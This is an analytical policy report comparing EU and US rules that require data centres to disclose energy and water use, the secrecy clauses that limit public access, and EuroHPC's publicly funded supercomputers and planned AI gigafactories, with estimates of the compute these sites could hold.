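The duty applies to data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment have an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Cooling doesn't count towards the threshold. At about 1.1 kilowatts each, roughly 450 H100-equivalents would reach 500 kilowatts, so the duty covers data centres far smaller than those used for frontier AI. A 5-megawatt community data centre would have to report, but a council with two AI servers would not. The directive exempts data centres that serve defence and civil protection.

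Operators report on each location separately, so a company can't hide one site's heavy water use in a company-wide average. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024, the second on 15 May 2025, and later ones every May. Each covers the previous calendar year. Operators send their figures to a national reporting system if their country has one, and otherwise directly to a European database.

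Germany has a stricter law. Its Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 makes data centres report from 300 kilowatts, or about 270 H100-equivalents.

### What officials learn, and what the public learns

Each report lists the data centre's owner and operator, its municipality and the month it opened. It gives the floor area, installed power, data traffic, and yearly energy and water use. It covers renewable energy, reused waste heat, and how much spare equipment is available if power or cooling fails.

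The reports don't have to name tenants. If Colossus 1 were in Europe, its report would presumably name SpaceXAI as the owner but not its tenant, Anthropic. The operator of a colocation centre may even collect the figures for customers' servers through an anonymous internal system.

The reports are also a poor guide to how much AI computing a site can do. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, found that the reports' measure of server capacity may not capture the performance of servers built around graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI.

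Even so, installed power is useful. Epoch AI has to infer the size of many sites from satellite images and building permits. An official with access to the database could add up the power of every European site that Microsoft or Amazon owns, which would give a rough upper limit on how many AI chips each company could be running in Europe. The Commission can see all the reports, and each national government can see those from its own territory, but host towns have no such access.

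For each country and for the whole Union, the public can see:

- the number of reporting data centres and how they divide by size
- total installed power, energy use and water use
- average efficiency, broken down by type and size where at least three data centres fall into a group

The largest size group starts at 10 megawatts, so it includes both a site with room for 9,000 H100-equivalents and one a hundred times larger.

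### How PUE and WUE hide size

The published averages include PUE and water usage effectiveness (WUE). WUE is the litres of water a data centre takes in divided by the kilowatt-hours of energy its computing equipment uses.

Suppose a data centre's computers use 10 megawatt-hours a day, and cooling and other overheads use another 3. Its PUE, total energy divided by computing energy, is 13 ÷ 10 = 1.3. If it also takes in 4,000 litres of water a day, its WUE is 4,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4. A site a hundred times larger can have exactly the same ratios:

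| | Small site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for computing, per day | 10 MWh | 1,000 MWh |
| Total energy, per day | 13 MWh | 1,300 MWh |
| Water, per day | 4,000 litres | 400,000 litres |
| PUE | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| WUE | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two ratios are the same for both sites, but the small site could keep about 380 H100-equivalents running and the large one about 38,000. Barnett estimates that 38,000 could be enough to train a frontier model. The large site would also use more than twice as much water as the whole Lancaster AI Hub may take from the city.

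PUE can get worse when a data centre saves energy. If the small site bought better computers that did the same work with 8 megawatt-hours, and its overheads stayed at 3, its total would fall from 13 to 11, but its PUE would rise from 1.3 to about 1.38. WUE does not distinguish between water from a wet region and water from a dry one. Improving one ratio can also worsen the other, because some ways of cooling save electricity by using more water.

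### A third of data centres reported

In the first round, 770 data centres reported, about 35% of the estimated 2,199 in the Union.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| European Union | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The 35% is only a rough measure of compliance. The consultants estimated the total of 2,199 data centres from a voluntary online directory, industry associations and other sources, and couldn't find out how many were above 500 kilowatts. Of the 770 that reported, only 608 were above that size. If many of those that didn't report are below it, compliance was better than 35%, but nobody knows by how much. Five countries sent no data, and Estonia sent ranges that the consultants couldn't use.

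The reports also seem to have missed most of the electricity. The 770 data centres reported using an average of 19.8 gigawatt-hours each in a year, or about 15 terawatt-hours in total. The International Energy Agency puts consumption by all data centres in the Union at around 68 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The comparison is rough because the reports were for 2023 and the larger figure presumably includes sites below the threshold, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 53 terawatt-hours.

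Some operators had practical reasons for not reporting. National systems were late, bulk uploads failed, and colocation companies often lacked figures for their customers' equipment or had promised to keep those figures private. Colocation centres made up 54% of the data centres that reported, so the problem with customer figures affects a large part of the industry.

The European Commission's consultants judged the data from 76.8% of the reporting data centres reliable, although their count of 151 centres with doubtful data implies about 80%. Some operators reported computer rooms with almost no electrical equipment, or more hours of full use than there are in a year.

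Installed power, the most useful figure for estimating computing capacity, looks particularly doubtful. The average was 17 megawatts, but the average energy use of the computing equipment is equivalent to only 1.8 megawatts of continuous demand, and data centres don't normally run at a tenth of their capacity. The medians, 1.3 megawatts installed and about 0.6 in use, are much more believable. A few operators may have entered watts where the form asked for kilowatts, which would greatly inflate the average but barely affect the median.

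The consultants still considered the sample large enough to show general trends. Their clearest result was that larger data centres use a smaller share of their energy on overheads. Average PUE fell from 1.64 for sites of 500 to 1,000 kilowatts to 1.21 for those above 10 megawatts. They also proposed that the database warn operators when they enter implausible figures.

The second round also had problems. The research firm Uptime Institute found in *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) that concerns over confidentiality had compromised it. The Netherlands published its data first and more openly than any other country, which let outsiders see how poor some of it still was. That is a good argument for openness, because people who know a site can spot errors that an automatic check would miss.

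### Microsoft's amendment

The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep confidential every figure reported for an individual data centre. It classes these figures in advance as commercially sensitive under the Union's laws on access to documents and environmental information. A resident who asks a ministry for a local data centre's report can therefore expect a refusal.

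Technology companies asked for this rule. A draft that the European Commission (2023) circulated in December 2023 already limited publication to aggregated data. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical articles that would also exempt the data from freedom of information requests. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) revealed in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that the final text adopted their article almost word for word. Video Games Europe also lobbied for the change, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. Microsoft is a member of both lobby groups.

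The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. This is partly right, because the directive had already limited the public database to aggregated figures and protected trade secrets. But the directive still allowed someone to question whether a particular figure was a trade secret. The regulation treats every figure as confidential, from server capacity to drinking water use.

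Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break the Union's own transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, thinks officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. These are expert opinions rather than a court ruling, but another of the scholars, Jerzy Jendrośka, spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention and could not recall a comparable case.

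Companies have a reasonable commercial interest in keeping some of the figures secret. A competitor who knew a site's installed power, server capacity and energy use could estimate how much computing its owner had to sell and how busy the machines were. Secrecy might also be justified on security grounds, since the figures could show a saboteur which sites have little backup power, but the clause relies only on commercial interests. Neither argument is strong for yearly water use. Competitors would gain little from knowing it, and people in a town that shares a river with the data centre have an obvious reason to ask.

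According to people close to the matter, the Commission has argued internally that operators might stop reporting if each site's figures were public. The trouble in the second round gives this worry some support. But operators are legally required to report, and most data centres did not report in the first round even with the secrecy clause in force. Fines would address non-reporting more directly.

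In May 2026, members of the European Parliament demanded that the Commission drop the clause (Pollet, 2026, *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*). One of them, Alexandra Geese, objected that the clause kept citizens and local governments from making informed decisions (Investigate Europe, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

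### What a national total leaves out

The published national totals are useful for planning power stations, but they don't show how concentrated ownership is. A country where 20 companies each own one data centre would have the same figures as a country where one company owns all 20, if the buildings and machines were the same.

The published figures are also of little use to a host town. Sweden's seven reporting data centres included two of 2 to 10 megawatts and two above 10. Neither group reached the minimum of three for publication, so the public could not see an average for either size. A Swedish town that wanted to know what a large data centre typically uses would have had to ask the developer.

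Smaller cloud companies face a similar problem, because the database doesn't show whether a hyperscaler has too little capacity in their country or far more than it needs. Knowing this would help them decide whether to build. Secrecy probably harms the hyperscalers less, because a company with many sites knows its own share of the national total and can afford to study its competitors by other means.

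Publishing every report would show who owns the data centres and how large they are, but not who rents the machines or what those tenants run. It would also not change who owns the data centres, who makes decisions about them or who receives the income.

### Public labels from 2027

The Commission's next step will make a little information about individual sites public. On 21 September 2026 it adopted a rating scheme for data centres above 500 kilowatts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to examine it. Under a draft from July, the European database would generate a public label for each site every year, starting by 15 August 2027. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Linklaters, compares the labels to those on household appliances.

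Each label grades PUE and WUE from A to G. A PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A, and anything above 1.90 gets a G. For WUE, the corresponding limits are 0.1 and 1 litre per kilowatt-hour. The label also covers the site's energy sources, its readiness to reuse waste heat, and its ability to adjust demand to suit the grid. Linklaters does not list total electricity or water use among the label's contents. The small and large sites in the example above would both get a C for energy, so a neighbour could not tell from that grade which site was larger.

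Labels might even send more business to the largest companies. Linklaters expects public bodies to use them to choose suppliers and investors to use them to decide what to finance. On the first round's averages, a typical site above 10 megawatts would get a B, and one of 500 to 1,000 kilowatts would get a D or worse. A council that chose its supplier by label could easily choose a hyperscaler over a local cooperative. That may well save energy, though small operators can do better than the average. Infomaniak's reported PUE of below 1.1 would earn an A if the company were in the Union. A council that also wants to depend less on a few large companies should not choose by label alone.

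CCIA, a technology trade association, also objected in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) that the scheme ignores engineering and geography. Geography does matter, because a data centre in Finland can cool its machines with outside air for much of the year and one in southern Spain often can't. A poor grade may therefore reflect the local climate as much as the operator's performance, but it is still useful to someone deciding where to build.

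### Minimum standards

The labels don't require data centres to improve. The Commission is considering minimum performance standards that would, and it plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027. A public consultation runs until 14 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

Data Center Dynamics' *European Energy Efficiency Directive published with mandatory data center reporting* noted in 2023 that Germany's Act already went beyond reporting to require specific performance. As passed that year, the Act required data centres opening from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 or better. In the first round of reporting across the Union, only data centres above 10 megawatts came close to 1.2 on average.

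DIGITALEUROPE (2026) opposes minimum standards at this stage, partly because it considers the data still too weak to base them on, and the first round of reporting supports that concern. But DIGITALEUROPE also asked for the secrecy that prevents outsiders from checking the data. Its objection would be more convincing if it supported publishing at least the energy and water use of each site.

The European Union wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. A leaked draft of an agreement to speed up construction would leave new green commitments voluntary, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026). Binding efficiency standards would be worthwhile because they would reduce the energy and water this expansion needs, but they would not limit how many data centres one company could build or how much of the new capacity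 it could own.

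## American laws on disclosing energy and water use

European officials receive a report on each large data centre, but the public sees mostly totals and averages. In 2026 New Jersey, Nebraska and California passed laws requiring operators to report on individual sites. The laws differ most in how much of that information residents may see. Two bills in the US Senate would create a national reporting requirement, and one of them would also limit the secrecy agreements that developers sign with local officials.

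### New Jersey's twice-yearly reports

Governor Mikie Sherrill signed New Jersey's law, S3379, on 27 August 2026, and it took effect at once. The law sets no minimum size for data centres. McKillop and McGowan (2026), in *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, explain that it covers any facility whose main services are storing, managing and processing digital data, except those that health-care providers use mainly for their own work. A small computing cooperative with its own data centre would have to report its energy and water use, but a town hall with a server room presumably would not, because computing isn't the building's main purpose.

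Operators report every six months to the Board of Public Utilities, the state's utility regulator. Data centres at least a year old had to file by late November 2026, and newer ones have until late February 2027. After three years the board will decide whether to make the duty permanent. Each report must include:

- the site's name, address, opening date and owner or operator
- its total energy use, and the part its computing equipment uses
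- its electricity supplier and any service agreements between them
- its on-site and backup power supplies, with their permits
- its total and peak daily water use, and where the water comes from

A data centre that receives a state subsidy must also report its PUE, its WUE and how much renewable energy and waste heat it uses.

Accounts of the law differ on what the public will see. ROI-NJ's *Legislation holding data centers accountable for water, energy use passes Senate* (2026) described a summary that would name no site and would need data from at least five. A New Jersey Monitor story republished by Good Good Good after the signing also said the data would be summarised. But the lawyers McKillop and McGowan read the enacted law as requiring the board to publish each report on its website within 30 days, with only the extra measures from subsidised sites kept confidential.

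The lawyers are probably right. The original bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026), required the board to publish the usage figures but, in the same paragraph, made information submitted under "this subsection" confidential, which may explain the confusion. A summary of the amended bill by the tracking service BillTrack50 applies the confidentiality only to performance and sustainability data. The first reports are due on the board's website by late December, which should settle the question.

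If the lawyers are right, the public reports will contain all the figures needed to calculate PUE and WUE, despite the confidentiality clause. The clause would still hide a subsidised site's use of renewable energy and waste heat.

Sherrill's predecessor, Phil Murphy, wanted New Jersey's board to keep everything confidential except anonymised figures in a report to the legislature. According to the law firm Pashman Stein Walder Hayden, the bill's sponsor, Senator M. Teresa Ruiz, then scaled it back to meet Murphy's concerns. But the version Sherrill signed still orders the board to publish basic usage data.

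### Nebraska asks about tax breaks

Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1010* (2026) covers only data centres with a peak demand of at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 8,000 H100-equivalents and their cooling. The law took effect in July, according to Baird Holm's *Nebraska Legislature Approves Bills Regulating Energy Storage Resources, Data Centers* (2026). By 30 September each year, the owner or operator must report the site's developers, owners, address, floor area, "annual electricity demand" and water use. "Demand" could mean either the energy used over the year or the highest load.

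Nebraska also requires each report to list the site's sales-tax exemptions and any payments it receives under the state's two main incentive programmes. This would let readers compare the state support a data centre receives with the power and water it uses. New Jersey and California do not require this information.

Reports go to a state department and to the Legislature's Natural Resources Committee. The reporting clause does not require publication or make the reports confidential, so public access probably depends on the state's general public records law. The same part of the statute does require public electricity suppliers to post the yearly energy use of each cryptocurrency mine on their websites, and the Legislature could have required the same for data centres.

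Data centres in Nebraska must also sign a community benefits agreement with the communities they affect. This is close to the state requirement the Federation of American Scientists recommended. But the clause doesn't specify what an agreement must contain, so a developer might satisfy it with a token payment.

### California drops water

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1577 on 21 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), gives officials better electricity figures than either of the other state laws. Operators of data centres of 10 megawatts or more must report monthly figures to the state's Energy Commission at least once a year. They must give their highest load, total energy use, PUE, generator fuel and the installed electrical capacity of their computing equipment. This capacity is especially useful for estimating compute because it excludes cooling.

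The law lets regulators see how individual data centres use the grid, but the public will see much less, because the commission publishes the information only in anonymised and aggregated form. According to Industry Insider, Ethan Rarick, director of a state oversight body called the Little Hoover Commission, had supported the bill because regulators relied on aggregated data that made individual centres' grid use hard to see.

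AB 1577 as enacted does not require data centres to report water use, although an earlier version, described in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting*, required operators to report water consumption and WUE every month. In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 93, which would have made data centres tell their water supplier how much they expected to use before applying for a business licence, according to Assemblymember Papan's office (2025). He wrote that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements about operational details" without knowing the effect on businesses and their customers (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2025). Legislators tried again in 2026 with AB 2619, which DLA Piper's *California bills and federal actions focus on data center water, energy* (2026) describes as tying water reports to business licences.

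California's law gives towns information while they can still refuse a data centre. A developer applying for a discretionary permit must give the city or county its best estimates of the site's yearly energy use, on-site power generation and noise at the property boundary. In New Jersey, data centres start reporting only after they open, although a town could look up what the developer's other sites in the state use.

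The law is less clear about what a Californian town may tell its residents. It forbids agencies to reveal energy consumption data for "a specific data center customer". If "customer" means a tenant of the data centre, the town can probably release the estimate for the whole site, but if it means the data centre itself, as a customer of the electricity company, the town can't.

### Two bills in Congress

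Senator Durbin introduced the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4213; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. The bill would require operators to report every year on each data centre with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts. The reports would include monthly totals for energy and water use, and forecasts for at least the next five years with proposals for using less. Anyone planning to build or expand a data centre of that size would also have to file a five-year forecast.

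These reports would normally go to the state. Each state would then send anonymised totals to the Environmental Protection Agency and the departments of Energy and Agriculture, which would publish figures by region. If a state had no reporting programme, operators would report directly to the federal agencies, which could fine them $20,000 a day for not reporting.

Durbin's bill would let affected local governments request the reports on individual sites, which is its best feature for host towns. European towns have no such right. The forecasts would also be useful, because a company that expects to triple its electricity use probably expects to at least triple its compute. But forecasts can be wrong, and a developer unsure of its plans has reason to guess high in order to reserve power.

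Senator Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also apply to data centres starting at 25 megawatts, but it would go further by publishing each site's report on federal websites. Operators would disclose monthly electricity and water use, peak demand, long-term power contracts, water rights, emissions and backup power. Fines could reach $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for knowingly withholding or falsifying a report.

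Warner's bill would also end "bonus depreciation" for AI data centres, a tax rule that lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year of use. At the 21% federal rate, a company that buys $1 billion of chips saves $210 million in tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42 million a year. The total is the same, but getting the money sooner makes it easier to pay for the next purchase.

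The bill's tax and disclosure rules are independent of each other. A data centre could keep the deduction by earning a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. Filing every report would not preserve the deduction, and the penalty for missing one would be a fine. The tax change would apply to any data centre that has at least one graphics processor and uses at least a fifth of its capacity for AI, so a small taxable competitor would lose the deduction along with Amazon.

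| Law or bill | Status | Smallest site covered | Covers water? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey S3379 | In force since August 2026 | No minimum | Yes | Reports on each site, on the lawyers' reading |
| Nebraska LB 1010 | In force since July 2026 | 10 MW | Yes | Not specified |
| California AB 1577 | Signed September 2026 | 10 MW | No | Anonymised totals |
| S. 4213 (Durbin) | Introduced March 2026 | 25 MW | Yes | Regional totals |
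| Warner's bill | Introduced 2026 | 25 MW | Yes | Reports on each site |

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsor has to start again.

### Non-disclosure agreements

A developer looking for a site often asks local officials and the electricity company to sign a non-disclosure agreement before revealing its name or how much power it needs. The officials can then work on the project, but they can't answer residents' questions about it. Secrecy lets the developer buy land before the price rises and compare offers from several towns. Residents may not learn who the developer is until the permit application becomes public, which leaves them little time to organise.

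Warner's bill would cancel the parts of these agreements that block the disclosures it requires. A developer could no longer penalise an electricity company for giving figures to the government, or insist on approving them first. The bill would also protect towns and utilities from being sued for complying. Companies could still keep everything else secret, including, it seems, who is behind a project while a town is considering it. A new data centre would not have to file until 180 days before opening, long after the town had granted its permits.

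Georgia's SB 421 would have restricted agreements between developers and local governments. State legislatures are well placed to impose such restrictions because they set the powers of towns and counties and can stop officials from signing.

Laws can also require secrecy. Nebraska requires a customer that wants more than 20 megawatts to tell the electricity supplier whether it has made a similar request elsewhere that could cause it to change or withdraw this one. A town needs this information when a developer threatens to go to a neighbouring town, but the law bars the supplier from sharing it.

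### Why operators want secrecy

Data-centre companies usually call their electricity and water figures proprietary. In many states they don't have to defend that claim in public, because the electricity company files the contracts with the regulator. Ari Peskoe, director of the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, said regulators almost always keep this information confidential at the company's request, according to an article carried by e-mc2.gr.

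The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for power contracts, because a competitor that knew what a company had agreed to pay could ask for the same terms. New Jersey nevertheless requires operators to report their service agreements, and McKillop and McGowan warn clients that the details may become public.

Industry opponents of California's bill also argued that disclosing cooling temperatures and generator types would show an attacker where a data centre was weak, even if the state removed the names. The enacted law covers generator types but not cooling temperatures. The security argument has some force for backup power but very little for a yearly electricity total.

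Opponents also objected to the cost of complying, telling Californian legislators that the bill duplicated existing reports and would harm mid-sized operators with few staff. Hyperscalers can easily spare staff for the reporting, so a badly designed duty could slightly favour them. California's 10-megawatt threshold avoids much of this problem, but New Jersey's law has no threshold.

Some of the figures are already public. At a public hearing in February 2026, a speaker put the electricity use of Meta's data centre in Sarpy County at about 160 megawatts, according to a transcript from the Nebraska Legislature (2026).

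### What older disclosure laws achieved

Older reporting rules give some idea of what disclosure can do. Since 1987 American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each site. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989, which suggests that investors had learned something new. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries.

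The factories supplied their own numbers, however. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the cuts that factories reported with readings from air-quality monitors, which did not always show a similar fall. Ben Dziobek of the Climate Revolution Action Network raises the same concern about New Jersey, objecting that operators will submit their figures without an independent audit (Knapp, 2026, *Sherrill acts on data centers. Critics want more*). Water and electricity companies could check most of these figures against their own meters, so the problem is easier to fix than it was for smokestacks.

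The evidence from drinking water is stronger. In the late 1990s the US government began requiring water suppliers to report their water quality each year, and larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. It estimated that mailing the reports cut violations of water standards by 30% to 44% at the larger suppliers, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

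The effect on buildings was much smaller. *Does Information Provision Shrink the Energy Efficiency Gap?* (Palmer and Walls, 2015) compared office buildings in cities that required owners to measure and disclose energy use with offices elsewhere. Utility bills fell by about 3% in the cities with this requirement.

Disclosure seems to work best when the figures reach people who care about them and can put pressure on the company. The Massachusetts suppliers had to send bad news to every customer's home. New Jersey's figures will appear on a regulator's website, and most of a data centre's customers live elsewhere and may not care how much water it uses. A modest effect on efficiency therefore seems more likely than a large one. These studies measured pollution, violations and bills, so they provide no evidence that disclosure changes who owns an industry.

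### What disclosure does to power

Host towns are the most likely to gain power from the reports. At least 38 New Jersey municipalities voted to block data centres in the year before the law, so a town's threat to refuse one is credible there. Two days before the law was signed, the state sent towns advice on negotiating community benefits agreements, according to the New Jersey Governor's Office. A town could look up the peak daily water use of a developer's existing data centre and write a similar figure into a contract as a limit, much as Lancaster did with its developers' forecast.

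Disclosure does little for a town that cannot refuse a data centre or has already approved one. In Tittel (2026), *Governor Sherrill’s data center bills aren’t guardrails. They’re green lights*, a former director of the state's Sierra Club complains that New Jersey is counting the damage while allowing it. The law sets no cap on water or energy use. On the same day, Sherrill also ended a tax-credit programme for data centres, but left in place $250 million already awarded to CoreWeave for a site in Kenilworth that should create 143 permanent jobs. Because CoreWeave is subsidised, it will have to tell the board how much of the site's energy is renewable, but taxpayers won't see the figure.

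Reporting doesn't limit anything by itself, as Tittel says, but a limit is hard to set or enforce without figures. When California's legislature considered AB 1577, the bill's author told colleagues that the state didn't know how many data centres it had, where they were or how much energy they used, according to an analysis by the legislature.

### What a meter can show about AI

Reports on individual sites could help people outside government estimate how much compute each company owns. Meta's site in Sarpy County, for example, uses 160 megawatts. If cooling and other overheads add 10% to the energy its computers use, about 145 megawatts go to computing. That would run roughly 100,000 H100s, or newer chips equivalent to about 175,000 H100s. This is an upper limit, since the site also runs ordinary servers for Meta's other services. With similar figures for all of Meta's sites, an outsider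 could calculate an upper limit on its total compute without guessing from satellite photographs.

Aggregated figures don't allow this because, like Europe's national totals, they don't show who owns each site. They may not show each site's size either. If a state reports that five unnamed data centres together draw 400 megawatts, each might draw 80, or one might draw 360 and the other four 10 each.

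Even a full report on each site would not show who directs the computing. The three state laws require reports to name owners, operators or developers, but not tenants. California defines the operator as whoever runs the whole facility, regardless of which companies rent equipment inside it. Adding the main tenants' names to the form would be a small change and would reveal more about control than another efficiency measure would.

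Electricity use is also a poor guide to what an AI system can do. Because algorithms keep improving, a data centre whose electricity use is flat may be running far more capable models than it did a year earlier. A monthly total also doesn't show whether a company is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, outsiders would need the kind of access to internal data that Anthropic gave METR, and none of these laws or bills would require a company to grant it.

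## Publicly owned computing in Europe and the United States

Disclosure laws don't change who owns the machines, but a government can go further and buy or rent machines itself. Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns or pays for and allocates by public rules. The main European example is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a Luxembourg-based body through which the European Union and some 30 countries jointly buy supercomputers. These are far larger than the machines at any municipal or cooperative site. The United States has a pilot programme that mostly shares out existing machines and donated cloud time, and California has a plan for public compute.

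### Who pays, owns and votes

Under EuroHPC's 2021 founding regulation, the European Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running the largest supercomputers, and the host country or a group of countries pays the rest. EuroHPC owns each machine, and a host such as a national research centre runs it. The Union and the paying countries divide the computing time in proportion to their contributions. After at least five years, EuroHPC may transfer the machine to the host for its remaining value, sell it or scrap it.

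| Type of machine | The Union pays | Who pays the rest | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supercomputers | Up to 50% | Host country or countries | EuroHPC |
| Mid-range supercomputers | Up to 35% | Host country or countries | EuroHPC and those countries |
| Supercomputers for industry | Up to 35% of the purchase price | Companies | EuroHPC, alone or with the companies |
| Gigafactories, as now planned | For computing time worth up to 17% of the equipment's cost | Participating countries (at least as much as the Union) and companies | The consortium that builds the site |

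In January 2026 the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the Union's contribution to EuroHPC from €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion, which participating countries must at least match. That gives EuroHPC over €8.2 billion of public money for several years of machines, research and training. By comparison, Anthropic's computing and related infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in one quarter of 2026.

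The Commission and each country have a seat on EuroHPC's governing board. The Commission holds half the votes and must cast them as a block, so nothing passes without it. On general matters, the countries share the other half equally. Most decisions about supercomputers need the Commission plus 55% of the member states, representing 65% of their population.

For some decisions about a single machine, countries vote in proportion to what they paid towards it, and a proposal needs 75% of all votes. If three countries paid 60%, 30% and 10% of the national share, they would have 30%, 15% and 5% of all votes, and the Commission would have the other 50%. The largest contributor could block a proposal alone, because the remaining votes would total only 70%, but neither of the smaller contributors could. This is closer to a company limited by shares than to a cooperative, except that every voter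 is a public authority. The industry associations that belong to EuroHPC must arrange contributions of at least €900 million but have no vote on the board.

### Getting time on a machine

The Union's share of computing time is free for public-sector users, for company research that the Union funds, and for small firms working on their own innovations. These users apply through open calls, and expert reviewers normally decide who gets time. All of them except the small firms must openly share what they learn. Companies with ordinary commercial work pay market prices, and EuroHPC can sell them no more than a fifth of the Union's time on each machine. The host countries allocate their own share.

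JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). If the European Union paid the full half of the machine's cost, it would control computing time equivalent to 12,000 H100s and could sell the equivalent of at most 2,400 H100s commercially.

EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). JUPITER and France's Alice Recoque are the first in Europe to reach exascale, a billion billion operations per second. Several of the machines now serve "AI Factories", centres that give start-ups and small firms free computing time and help using it. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 factories and 13 smaller "antennas", some in countries without a factory.

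Some AI Factories do not yet have their main supercomputer. The one in Sofia, for example, took bids until June 2026 for a machine it planned to install by the end of the year, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of Discoverer++* (2026). EuroHPC will own the machine. The Union also wants larger facilities because the Council expects even the most advanced AI Factories to develop "mainly middle-range AI models".

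### Seven gigafactories

The European Union uses the term "AI gigafactory" for a data centre that can train and run very large models. The tender sets a minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents for a moderate site and 100,000 for a larger one, three to four times JUPITER's capacity. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion.

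None of the AI gigafactories exists yet. EuroHPC intended to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. It took bids for up to three sites until 3 December 2026. For the others, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budgets.

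Private investors are supposed to provide about €20 billion of the total and governments over €10 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Most of the public money is uncertain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the Union has committed only €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Consortia that bid now are therefore counting on money that the Union has not yet approved. Each site in the group of three can receive up to €200 million from the Union in the first phase and up to €800 million more in the second, when it must reach at least four times the capacity of Europe's most powerful AI Factory, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

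The public will own none of this equipment. The 2026 regulation let the Union either pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. EuroHPC's tender uses the second option. If the participating countries also buy 17%, the public will get roughly a third of the computing time, or less if the price also has to cover electricity and staff. The consortium raises the rest of the money, pays the running costs and sells the remaining time.

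Governments keep some control over each site through a body made up of the Commission and the paying countries. This body must approve any change of ownership that affects public interests, any move of critical equipment out of the Union, and any significant change in the site's purpose. It must also approve access for foreign organisations that might endanger the Union's interests. The organisation leading the consortium must be under European control. The Council of the European Union's draft *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (November 2025) would weight countries' votes on matters concerning this body by what each had committed to the site. Under guidance that EuroHPC JU issued before the call, a country that pledges money pays nothing if no site there wins, so countries without a gigafactory would probably have little say.

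### How much computing is this?

The five hyperscalers owned about 14.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. JUPITER's 24,000 chips are 0.17% of that (24,000 ÷ 14,200,000). The seven gigafactories would have between 525,000 and 700,000 chips in total (7 × 75,000 to 7 × 100,000).

| | H100-equivalents | Compared with the hyperscalers' 14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 0.17% |
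| All 12 EuroHPC machines, if each matched JUPITER | 288,000 | 2% |
| Seven gigafactories (planned) | 525,000–700,000 | 3.7%–4.9% |
| The public's third of the gigafactories | about 180,000–240,000 | 1.3%–1.7% |
| OpenAI, December 2025 (mostly rented) | 1,743,000 | 12% |

The second row is far too high, because most of the 12 machines are much smaller than JUPITER. The gigafactory rows are also too high, because they compare sites that will open in 2028 at the earliest with what the hyperscalers owned in 2025. The world's total tripled in 2025. If it only doubles each year after that, it will reach about 113 million by mid-2028 (20 million × 2^2.5), and even 700,000 would be 0.6% of it.

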